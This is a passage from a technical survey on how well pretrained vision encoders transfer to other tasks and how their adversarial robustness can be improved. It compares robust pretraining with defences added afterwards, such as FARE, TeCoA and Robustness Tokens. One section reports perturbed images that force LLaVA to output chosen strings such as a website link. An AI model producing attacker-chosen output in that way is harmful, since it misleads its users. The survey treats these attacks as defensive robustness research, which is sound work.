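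Averaging over datasets needs some care, because a gain of one percentage point means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, therefore averaged the log odds of a correct answer,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1. From a starting point of 50%, doubling the odds means reaching about 67%.

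### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on other datasets. They trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same settings and tested them on 12 datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer performance was 0.99 for linear classifiers and 0.96 after full fine-tuning. For networks trained from scratch, it was 0.55 overall but 0.86 on the larger datasets, so good architectures carry over even without their pretrained weights.

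Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. The benefit was small on Cars and Aircraft, two datasets with closely similar classes. The best network reached 93.3% on Cars after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, while on Aircraft the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more photographs of cars than the Cars dataset does, but sorts them into ten broad classes instead of 196 specific models. Across the datasets, fine-tuning also came close to its best accuracy in about one seventeenth as many steps as training from scratch.

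In Kornblith and colleagues' study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer performance depended on how the networks were trained. When they used publicly released weights instead of their own, they found no significant correlation for linear classifiers. They traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and dropout (switching off random units). These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed average transfer performance by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks.

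Newer encoders give clearer exceptions. While Siméoni and colleagues were training DINOv3, its ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but its segmentation got worse after about 200,000 updates and eventually fell below its early level. They fixed this by adding a loss that keeps the similarities between patches of an image close to those in an earlier copy of the model. They also compared AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP, two image-text encoders that both score 87.9% on ImageNet. At finding a particular artwork in a museum's collection, AIMv2 scored 29.5 out of 100 and EVA-CLIP scored 0.5.

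### Results for current encoders

Three leading families of encoders date from 2025. DINOv3 learned from images alone. Meta's Perception Encoder (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) learned from 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then from 22 million captioned videos. Google's SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined image-text training with caption writing and self-supervised losses.

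Siméoni and colleagues compared the largest versions, keeping their weights frozen. The first four scores in the table are percentage accuracies of linear classifiers. The last three are scores out of 100, computed from the features without training a classifier.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 66.4 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
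| Average of 12 smaller datasets | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| iNaturalist 2021 (species) | 86.1 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Oxford landmarks, hard queries | 58.2 | 60.7 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| Finding a particular artwork | 44.6 | 55.4 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Tracking objects through video | 76.6 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 49.8 |

The image-text encoders are slightly ahead on broad categories, while DINOv3 is far ahead when the task depends on exact appearance or position. DINOv3 also has several times as many parameters as the others, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training without captions.

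The ranking changes for zero-shot classification. DINOv3 first needs a text encoder trained to match it. With one, a mid-sized DINOv3 reached 82.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for CLIP, 83.1% for SigLIP 2 and 83.5% for Perception Encoder at the same size. The largest Perception Encoder reached 85.4%, and it identified aircraft models with 78.2% accuracy without any labelled examples from the aircraft dataset.

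Frozen encoders can compete with fully tuned systems on harder tasks too. On COCO, a standard object detection test, Siméoni and colleagues scored 66.1 by training a 100-million-parameter detector on top of a frozen DINOv3. A system built on a version of Perception Encoder scored 66.0 after training about two billion parameters.

### Satellite images and chest X-rays

General-purpose encoders can do well on images that look little like their training data. DINOv3, trained mainly on images from public Instagram posts, averaged 81.6% on six satellite classification tasks with its weights frozen. DOFA, a specialised model that was fine-tuned and also receives wavelengths outside the visible range, averaged 79.9%. A separate DINOv3 trained only on satellite images did slightly worse on these tasks, but its error in estimating the height of French forests was about 7% lower.

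Results on chest X-rays show further limits. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv3, DINOv2 and ordinary ImageNet pretraining on 816,183 images from seven datasets. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

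At 224 × 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2. At 512 × 512, a ConvNeXt starting from DINOv3 weights gave the best results on all six adult X-ray datasets, with scores from 82.3% to 90.5%. The gains were largest for small abnormalities and those with fine boundaries. DINOv3 gave no significant benefit on children's X-rays.

Full fine-tuning mattered more than model size in this field. Features from the frozen seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 gave worse results than fully fine-tuned models with fewer than 90 million parameters. A hospital that fully fine-tunes a model changes its encoder, which may weaken attacks computed on the public version, but any robustness the public encoder had helps only if it remains after fine-tuning.

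### What a user with few labels gains

The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 82.5% on ImageNet with ten labelled images per class, less than 1% of the training set. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the whole set typically scores about 76%. The same SigLIP 2 model scored 85.0% when given only the class names. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on SigLIP 2 features from all 1.28 million images, at a higher resolution, and it reached 89.1%, so the other 99% of the labels added less than seven percentage points.

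ImageNet's classes are mostly things that people often photograph and describe online, which suits an encoder trained on web images. The benefit may be smaller for rarer subjects. In the older study by Kornblith and colleagues, pretraining helped substantially on every dataset when labels were scarce. With 47 to 800 labelled images in total, a linear classifier did at least as well as full fine-tuning. But on Aircraft, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at 16 images per class.

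A user with few labelled images could hardly train a robust network alone. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a simple data model, learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one.

### Do robust ImageNet models transfer better?

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust encoders often transferred better than clean-trained ones, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. This gives less reason to keep clean-trained encoders for transfer.

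The study trained four networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. It trained each both in the ordinary way and adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and three attack steps per update. It then moved the networks to 12 datasets by either fitting a new last layer or fine-tuning everything, always on clean images. For each dataset, it picked the best architecture, settings and budget in one set of runs and measured accuracy in ten new runs.

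The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Last layer only: robust | Ordinary | Full fine-tuning: robust | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.2 | 38.5 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 50.8 | 48.4 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 81.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 60.1 | 89.2 | 86.2 |
| Caltech-101 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 86.5 |
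| Cars | 51.4 | 44.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Textures | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Flowers | 92.1 | 91.8 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| Food | 69.3 | 65.7 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Pets | 92.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.8 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 63.9 |

When only a new last layer was trained, the robust networks did better on every dataset, though only slightly on textures, flowers and pets. Full fine-tuning reduced most of the gaps to about one point or less. The best robust ResNet-50 also did better than the ordinary one at object detection and segmentation. On one detection benchmark, however, the comparison favours the robust networks because it sets the best of twelve against a single ordinary network.

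ResNet-50's results at individual budgets are less favourable to robust training. The ImageNet row below gives its accuracy on ImageNet, and the other rows give its accuracy with a new last layer.

| ℓ2 budget in pretraining | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
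| Food | 65.5 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 |

At a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50 transferred better than the ordinary one on three of the 12 datasets and worse on nine. Outside the two CIFAR datasets, the budgets that gave the best transfer were mostly much smaller, too small to offer much protection. The study therefore gives little reason to expect one encoder to combine the best transfer performance with useful robustness.

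Some of the gains may also come from unnoticed differences between training runs. In the widest network, a budget of just 0.01 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% and Food accuracy from 65.0% to 69.3%. Spread evenly, that budget allows a change of less than a hundredth of one brightness step per pixel value. In ResNet-50, the same budget added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on Food. Kornblith and colleagues found that small differences in training can greatly change how well frozen features transfer, so such a difference between the wide network's two runs could explain part of its gain.

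The ordinary CIFAR-10 baseline looks low as well. Shafahi and colleagues obtained 90.5% from a clean-trained ResNet-50 with a new last layer, about 11 points more than Salman and colleagues reported, and found the robust encoder slightly less accurate. The robust encoder's benefit on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on how the new layer is trained.

### Why robust features might help

Salman and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network's features closer to those people use. Earlier work had found that an image can be approximately reconstructed from its features much more easily with a robust network than with an ordinary one. They argue that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer, but that raising one tends to lower the other. To support this, they trained six more architectures with a budget of 3 and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally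 transferred better, as ordinary networks do.

They attribute the differences between datasets to how fine the distinguishing details are. Suppose a single pixel separates two classes, with a value of 0 in one and $\delta$ in the other. An ordinary network can learn to use that pixel however small $\delta$ is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size $\varepsilon$ will miss it if $\delta<\varepsilon$. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network turns each original pixel into a block of several, which moves the classes further apart.

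To test this, they shrank the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. For ResNet-50 on pets, pretraining with a budget of 3 lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 82.5% on the original photographs but raised it from 54.0% to 69.4% on the shrunken ones. Accuracy on food changed in the same way. These results support the explanation, but shrinking an image also removes fine texture, so the test can't show whether the size of the differences or the kind of feature matters more.

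The evidence from newer encoders is indirect. Perception Encoder scores 78.2% on Aircraft, 94.7% on Cars and 96.9% on Food without any labels, far above the robust networks with a new last layer. These scores explain why a user would choose it over a robust ResNet, but it is larger and was trained on vastly more data, so they don't show that adversarial pretraining would fail to improve it. Ngnawé and colleagues compared newer architectures and found that robust pretraining usually gave no advantage in clean accuracy, but they fine-tuned adversarially, whereas Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images. A direct test would train a modern encoder twice on the same web-scale data, once with adversarial perturbations and once without.

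### The case for hardening an existing encoder

Pretraining takes a lot of compute even without generating attacks during training. Siméoni and colleagues put the final training run of the largest DINOv3 at 61,440 hours on H100 chips, or ten days on 256 of them. MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's method, took 368,640 hours on older A100 chips for its largest model. The final run is also a small part of the compute used in development. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole DINOv3 project used about nine million chip-hours, nearly 150 times as many as the final run.

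Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for each run by about four with three attack steps per update, and by about eight with seven. Training DINOv3 this way would take roughly 250,000 or 490,000 chip-hours, respectively, not counting failed runs.

Building on a released encoder takes much less compute. In *CanViT*, for example, Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a new kind of model, which examines a scene in a series of close-ups, to reproduce the features of a frozen DINOv3. The training took 166 hours on one H100.

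Outsiders often can't obtain the training data either. SigLIP 2 was trained on WebLI, an internal Google collection of ten billion images. For DINOv3, Meta selected 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion Instagram posts and added smaller public datasets. The choice of images matters as well as their number, since in shorter test runs a model trained on the unselected pool scored 70.1% on iNaturalist 2021, compared with 87.0% for the chosen mixture. Perception Encoder is a partial exception because its image-text pairs came from public sources, but anyone repeating its training would still have to process 86 billion examples.

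Protecting an encoder matters more when many tasks share it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) calls a frozen, shared encoder a single point of failure, since attacks can ruin classification, segmentation and image retrieval. A defence that keeps the encoder's features stable could protect all three.

Replacing the encoder would affect every system that depends on it. Tschannen and colleagues gave SigLIP 2 the same architecture as its predecessor so that existing users could swap in the new weights. A robust encoder could be just as easy to install, but a classifier or language model fitted to the old features may not work with the new ones. Fixing this in PaliGemma could mean retraining the whole system. Input processing avoids the problem because it doesn't change the encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning also avoids it if the new features stay close enough to the old ones.

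### The case for robust pretraining

The compute figures can also support the opposite conclusion. A developer runs pretraining once, and everyone who downloads the encoder benefits. If the defence is added afterwards, each user has to choose, test and run one. A test-time defence that needs ten times the compute needs it for every image, for as long as the system runs.

Controlled experiments also give some support for starting with a robust encoder. A classifier can inherit robustness or weakness from pretraining, and the loss of clean accuracy may shrink as models grow. Salman and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 16.7 points for ResNet-18, 13.0 for ResNet-50, 10.1 for a ResNet-50 twice as wide and 8.2 for one four times as wide. With a fixed budget, wider robust networks also transferred better, while ordinary networks stopped improving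 with width. A robust encoder might lose little accuracy if the trend continued to billions of parameters, but four networks trained on one dataset are weak evidence that it would.

The two arguments apply to different people. Someone who needs DINOv3's accuracy today can't pretrain a robust equivalent, so a defence added after training is the only practical choice, whether or not it works well. A company planning its next encoder can train it on adversarial perturbations, and the high cost of repeating old training runs is no reason not to.

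### Accuracy under attack is missing from the benchmarks

Developers' reports use "robustness" to mean accuracy on several kinds of unattacked images rather than resistance to attack. The abstract of the Perception Encoder paper reports an "average zero-shot ImageNet robustness" of 86.6, which is the average accuracy on six image sets: ImageNet, a newer version of it, drawings, artistic renderings, objects in unusual settings, and photographs that earlier models got wrong. The last set is called ImageNet-Adversarial, although its images are unperturbed.

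DINOv3's developers also tested their model on common corruptions such as noise and blur, where it had the lowest error, 19.6, compared with 24.1 for the largest DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. These tests don't measure robustness to deliberate attacks, and DINOv2 classifiers can fall to 0% accuracy under a white-box attack. The chest X-ray study tested its models with wrong training labels and on images from other hospitals, which are real concerns in medicine but don't involve an attacker.

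Adding robust accuracy to these tables would take little computation compared with training the models. Running 50 steps of PGD on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes 2.5 million forward and backward passes. DINOv3 processed about four billion images in training, with several crops of each, so even at a higher test resolution the attack would need less than 1% as much computation. The result would be only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it would let users compare encoders on robustness as well as transfer performance before choosing one.

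## Experiments in hardening a released model by further training

A user who can't repeat CLIP's pretraining can still train the released encoder further on perturbed images. The three main versions of this adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP are TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE. Each runs PGD on the model as it trains and updates only the image encoder. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) still used all three as baselines.

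### Three loss functions

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) comes from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. If $s_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between an image and the sentence for class $k$, then, leaving out CLIP's constant multiplier, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\ln\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}} .$$

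Training pulls each perturbed image towards the sentence for its own class and away from the sentences for the other training classes. The loss includes no other sentences, so the features of images from unseen classes can drift.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tried to limit this drift. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{CE}}$. Let $P$ be the class probabilities from the model in training and $P_0$ those from the original CLIP. PGD first finds a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the cross-entropy, and the model then learns to reduce

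$$L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x+\delta)\,\|\,P_0(x+\delta)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x+\delta)\,\|\,P(x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The $\alpha$ term keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's, and the $\beta$ term brings its outputs for the perturbed image closer to its outputs for the clean one. The original model also receives the perturbed image and may misclassify it, so the $\alpha$ term can pull the model's outputs towards a wrong answer.

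FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained the new encoder $g$ to give every perturbed image the features that the original encoder $g_0$ gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

### Swapping the encoder into an existing system

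The question-answering model LLaVA relies on CLIP's features, so a new encoder can replace the old one without further training of LLaVA only if its features stay close to the originals. FARE is designed to keep them close. The allowed inputs include the unaltered image ($\delta=0$), so $L_{\text{FARE}}$ is at least $\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2^2$. When the loss is small, the new encoder therefore gives clean images nearly the same features as the old one did.

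Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that an image's cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\|g_0(x)\|_2}\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2 .$$

If the original feature vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, each similarity changes by at most 0.1, which could still reverse a close decision.

The same loss limits how far an attacker can move the embedding. Both $g(x+\delta)$ and $g(x)$ lie within $\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ of $g_0(x)$, so they are at most $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ apart. Nern and colleagues' bound for classifiers built on a frozen encoder uses this distance. The $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ limit isn't a certificate in practice, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum and the loss never reaches zero.

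TeCoA offers no such protection. Its loss depends only on cosine similarities, so training can change the lengths of the feature vectors arbitrarily, and LLaVA uses those vectors without normalising them.

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model, and averaged the scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. With encoders trained at 4/255, the clean average was 65.0 for FARE and 55.2 for TeCoA, compared with 76.2 for the original CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, the average was 26.3 for FARE, 24.0 for TeCoA and 1.0 for the original CLIP.

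They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact strings, such as a link to a website, using 25 images for each string. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 images with the original encoder and on none with either encoder trained at that budget. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and was much less successful with 500.

Swapping in the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 made LLaVA perform worse on clean images. Its accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, and it falsely detected objects more often.

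### Accuracy on ImageNet and on unseen datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs with ten PGD steps. They tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The attacks were two of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, each run for 100 steps and computed on the fine-tuned model itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ImageNet first in each pair and the average of the 13 unseen datasets second.

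| Encoder and training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 73.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 / 60.0 | 62.3 / 43.6 | 37.3 / 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 / 67.0 | 46.1 / 43.1 | 16.6 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 / 54.2 | 60.6 / 42.3 | 44.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 / 61.1 | 52.4 / 45.9 | 33.3 / 32.4 |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, but loses much more clean accuracy on other datasets. FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes from the PCAM tissue slides, where every encoder in the table performs close to chance. Without PCAM, both average about 31%, so FARE's advantage at that budget is in clean accuracy rather than robustness.

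The cost of FARE can be worked out from two rows. On unseen datasets, replacing CLIP with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 loses 12.0 points on clean images and gains 32.4 points on images attacked at 4/255. If a share $q$ of all images is attacked, the two encoders make equally many errors when

$$12.0\,(1-q)=32.4\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx0.27 .$$

A user who considers all errors equally harmful benefits from switching to the hardened model only if more than about 27% of images carry such an attack. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 3.6%.

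### PMG-AFT and the choice of training data

Wang and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with TeCoA on a smaller model, CLIP ViT-B/32. They fine-tuned the model on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and tested it on that set and 15 others. The perturbation budget was 1/255 throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Tiny-ImageNet: clean | AutoAttack | All 16 datasets: clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
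|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| TeCoA | 48.8 | 17.0 | 47.0 | 27.0 | 10.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.9 | 13.4 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 17.9 |

PMG-AFT is slightly less accurate on the training dataset but more accurate on average. Adding only the $\alpha$ term raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3%, but robust accuracy under PGD only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the $\beta$ term as well raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

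PMG-AFT lost its lead in a later test by its own developers. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained all three methods on COCO, a set of captioned photographs with object labels, using CLIP ViT-L/14 and a budget of 4/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 11 unseen datasets. It includes their new method, DAFT, which adds to FARE's loss a term that pulls each perturbed image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one.

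| Model | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 16.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1 | 26.5 | 16.8 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

Schlarmann and colleagues' tests include the same 11 datasets and use the same CLIP model, training budget and kinds of attack. Their encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 31.0% for FARE and 30.6% for TeCoA at 4/255. With fine-tuning on COCO instead, the averages were about 9 points lower for FARE and 14 points lower for TeCoA, much larger differences than the gap between FARE and DAFT. COCO is smaller and its labels cover only 80 kinds of object, which probably hurts TeCoA most because its loss depends on the class names. Other training settings may also have contributed.

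Even after fine-tuning on a training set as large as ImageNet, a model can be much less robust on other image sets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested PMG-AFT after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Against perturbations of up to 1/255, robust accuracy was 39.4% on ImageNet and averaged 19.7% on four other image sets that use ImageNet's classes. Fine-tuning on captioned web images gave 31.2% on ImageNet and an average of 20.6% on the other four.

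### Compute

FARE needs about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's pretraining, according to Schlarmann and colleagues. It trains for two epochs on ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images. Each image requires ten attack steps and one update, which makes about 28 million forward and backward passes in total. CLIP's pretraining took 32 epochs over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes.

Wang and colleagues trained on two consumer graphics cards, where an epoch of Tiny-ImageNet took 234 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 551 with TeCoA and 849 with PMG-AFT. Ten epochs of PMG-AFT therefore take about two and a half hours. In the later COCO comparison, the four methods' training times were within 8% of one another.

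TeCoA's original settings were also far from the best. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA was first trained with two PGD steps for ten epochs, and later work got better results with ten steps and two epochs.

### Prompts, low-rank updates and added modules

Some methods leave the encoder's weights frozen and train something small beside them. This saves memory and keeps the original model intact.

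Adversarial prompt tuning learns a fixed pattern to add to every image, extra input tokens for the transformer, or both. The defender trains the prompt once, before deployment, unlike methods that tune a new one for each image at test time. Wang and colleagues trained such prompts on Tiny-ImageNet with the TeCoA and PMG-AFT losses. Under PGD at 1/255, average accuracy was 18.3% with TeCoA's loss and 22.7% with PMG-AFT's, compared with 17.4% for undefended CLIP. Clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 28.5% with TeCoA's loss and to 36.0% with PMG-AFT's.

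The prompts worked much better on Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset they were trained on. With PMG-AFT's loss, prompt tuning reached 20.7% robust accuracy there, compared with 14.8% from updating the whole encoder, so the main problem was generalisation to other datasets. The TeCoA paper reports a related finding that prompt tuning is more effective than full fine-tuning without text supervision, but less effective with it.

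A low-rank update, as in LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 1,024 × 1,024 and the update has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,384 numbers, compared with about a million in $W$. Computation falls by less, because every PGD step must still pass through the whole network. Prompt tuning has the same limitation, and with TeCoA's loss it cut the time per epoch by only about a third.

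Perturbations that Pulfer and colleagues computed on the public DINOv2 encoder still worked on most images after LoRA fine-tuning, so keeping a low-rank update secret gives little protection by itself. Any substantial robustness would have to come from training the update on perturbed images.

If an attacker can give a picture of a dog the same features as a picture of a cat, a small module placed between the frozen encoder and the classifier receives the same input for both and must give the same output, however it was trained. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, adversarially trained only the final classifier on frozen encoders. Perturbations computed on the public encoders, without any knowledge of the new classifier, still succeeded more than half the time on average.

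*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) re-tests a small classifier built on the features of a frozen diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). This design adds random noise to each image, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged gradients over many random runs.

### Robustness Tokens and the problem of a secret defence

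Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, proposed adding ten private vectors to the sequence of patch tokens that a vision transformer processes. Let $r$ be the private tokens and $x'$ an image perturbed to fool the original encoder $g$. Training changes only $r$, to maximise

$$\cos\big(g([r,x]),\,g(x)\big)+\cos\big(g([r,x']),\,g(x)\big).$$

The first cosine keeps the clean features unchanged, and the second restores the features of the perturbed image. Training converges in fewer than 200 steps of eight images each. With 30 attack steps per training step, this takes about 6,200 gradient computations.

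Further training raised the largest DINOv2 model's ImageNet accuracy under PGD attack from 0.3% to 63.1%, and its accuracy on clean images from 85.2% to 85.6%. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.0% to 31.9% under attack but fell from 80.0% to 78.5% on clean images.

Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker knows the model's weights and training data. But the attacker computes every perturbation without the tokens, so all the attacks, including those from AutoAttack, are defence-unaware. If the tokens leak, an attacker can add them to the model and run PGD on the two together. The reported figures don't measure accuracy under that attack.

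LLaVA with a FARE encoder resisted transferred perturbations far better than direct attacks. On COCO captions at 4/255, it scored 105.3 against perturbations made for LLaVA with the original CLIP, about the same as on clean images, but 40.9 when the attack targeted the FARE version itself.

There is also reason to expect Robustness Tokens to do badly, because they learn only from perturbations aimed at the original encoder. In adversarial training, the attack changes as the model changes, so the model has to deal with each new weakness. Pulfer and colleagues concede that, because the tokens are so quick to train, an attacker might train similar ones to build a better attack. A defender could replace leaked tokens just as quickly, but this would help only if an attack on one set of tokens usually failed on another.

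Zhou and colleagues faced a similar question with Gen-AF, their method for fine-tuning an encoder and a classifier together. It has two stages.

1. Train on perturbed images, with a much lower learning rate for the encoder than for the classifier, and penalise changes in the relative distances between images' features.
2. Find the 20% of layers that matter least to robustness, and retrain only those on clean images.

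Tests of Gen-AF used universal perturbations of up to 10/255. With a small ResNet encoder fine-tuned on STL-10, Gen-AF reached 68.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under the AdvEncoder attack. TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, reached 50.8% clean accuracy and 50.7% under the attack. In a separate timing test, an epoch took 20.9 seconds with Gen-AF and 60.9 seconds with TRADES.

Gen-AF reduces computation partly by generating the perturbed training images once, before training begins, so the model isn't trained against attacks on its later weights. The test perturbations came from public encoders rather than the fine-tuned model, and they applied one pattern to all images, which is a weaker attack than a separate perturbation for each. These results support Gen-AF against an attacker who has only the public encoder, but the tests don't cover an attacker who obtains leaked fine-tuned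 weights.

### Adversarial training at larger scale

Huang and colleagues adversarially trained base-size DINOv3 models as ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. They then repeated the training, adding four million images from a diffusion model and a loss that brings the classifier's features closer to the diffusion model's. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Model and training | Clean | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2.0 |
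|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | 71.9 | 61.3 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt, with both additions | 76.3 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet only | 73.8 | 63.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| Vision transformer, with both additions | 76.9 | 67.4 | 55.5 | 55.8 |

RobustBench uses the same 4/255 budget for ImageNet. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation for each image, since adaptive attacks have often broken them, so its leading models all use adversarial training. The best of the eleven ranked models tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* kept 53.6%, less than either of Huang and colleagues' best models.

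TeCoA's encoder had about the same clean accuracy on ImageNet, 75.2%, but only 44.3% under attack at 4/255, although it is a larger model. The models had different starting points and training, so the gap of 11 to 12 points can't be attributed to longer training or more data alone. A TeCoA or FARE encoder can also classify images into any categories a user can describe, while Huang and colleagues' classifiers are limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

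Extra data can improve clean and robust accuracy together. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a network trained without generated images reached 84.6% clean accuracy and 55.3% under AutoAttack. A slightly smaller network reached 92.4% and 67.3% with 20 million generated images and 12 times as many epochs. These results fit Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robust learning needs more examples. They also suggest that much of the accuracy lost in smaller experiments is avoidable, unlike the loss in Tsipras and colleagues' data model.

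### Other norms, larger budgets and new tasks

Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations carries over only partly to ℓ2. An ℓ2 budget of 2.0 is only about 1.3/255 per value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, but an attacker who concentrates it can exceed the training budget of 4/255 in places. Huang and colleagues' best ConvNeXt had 67.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 but only 47.6% under this ℓ2 attack. The best vision transformer had almost the same ℓ∞ results but 55.8% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, so ℓ∞ accuracy alone doesn't predict robustness under another norm.

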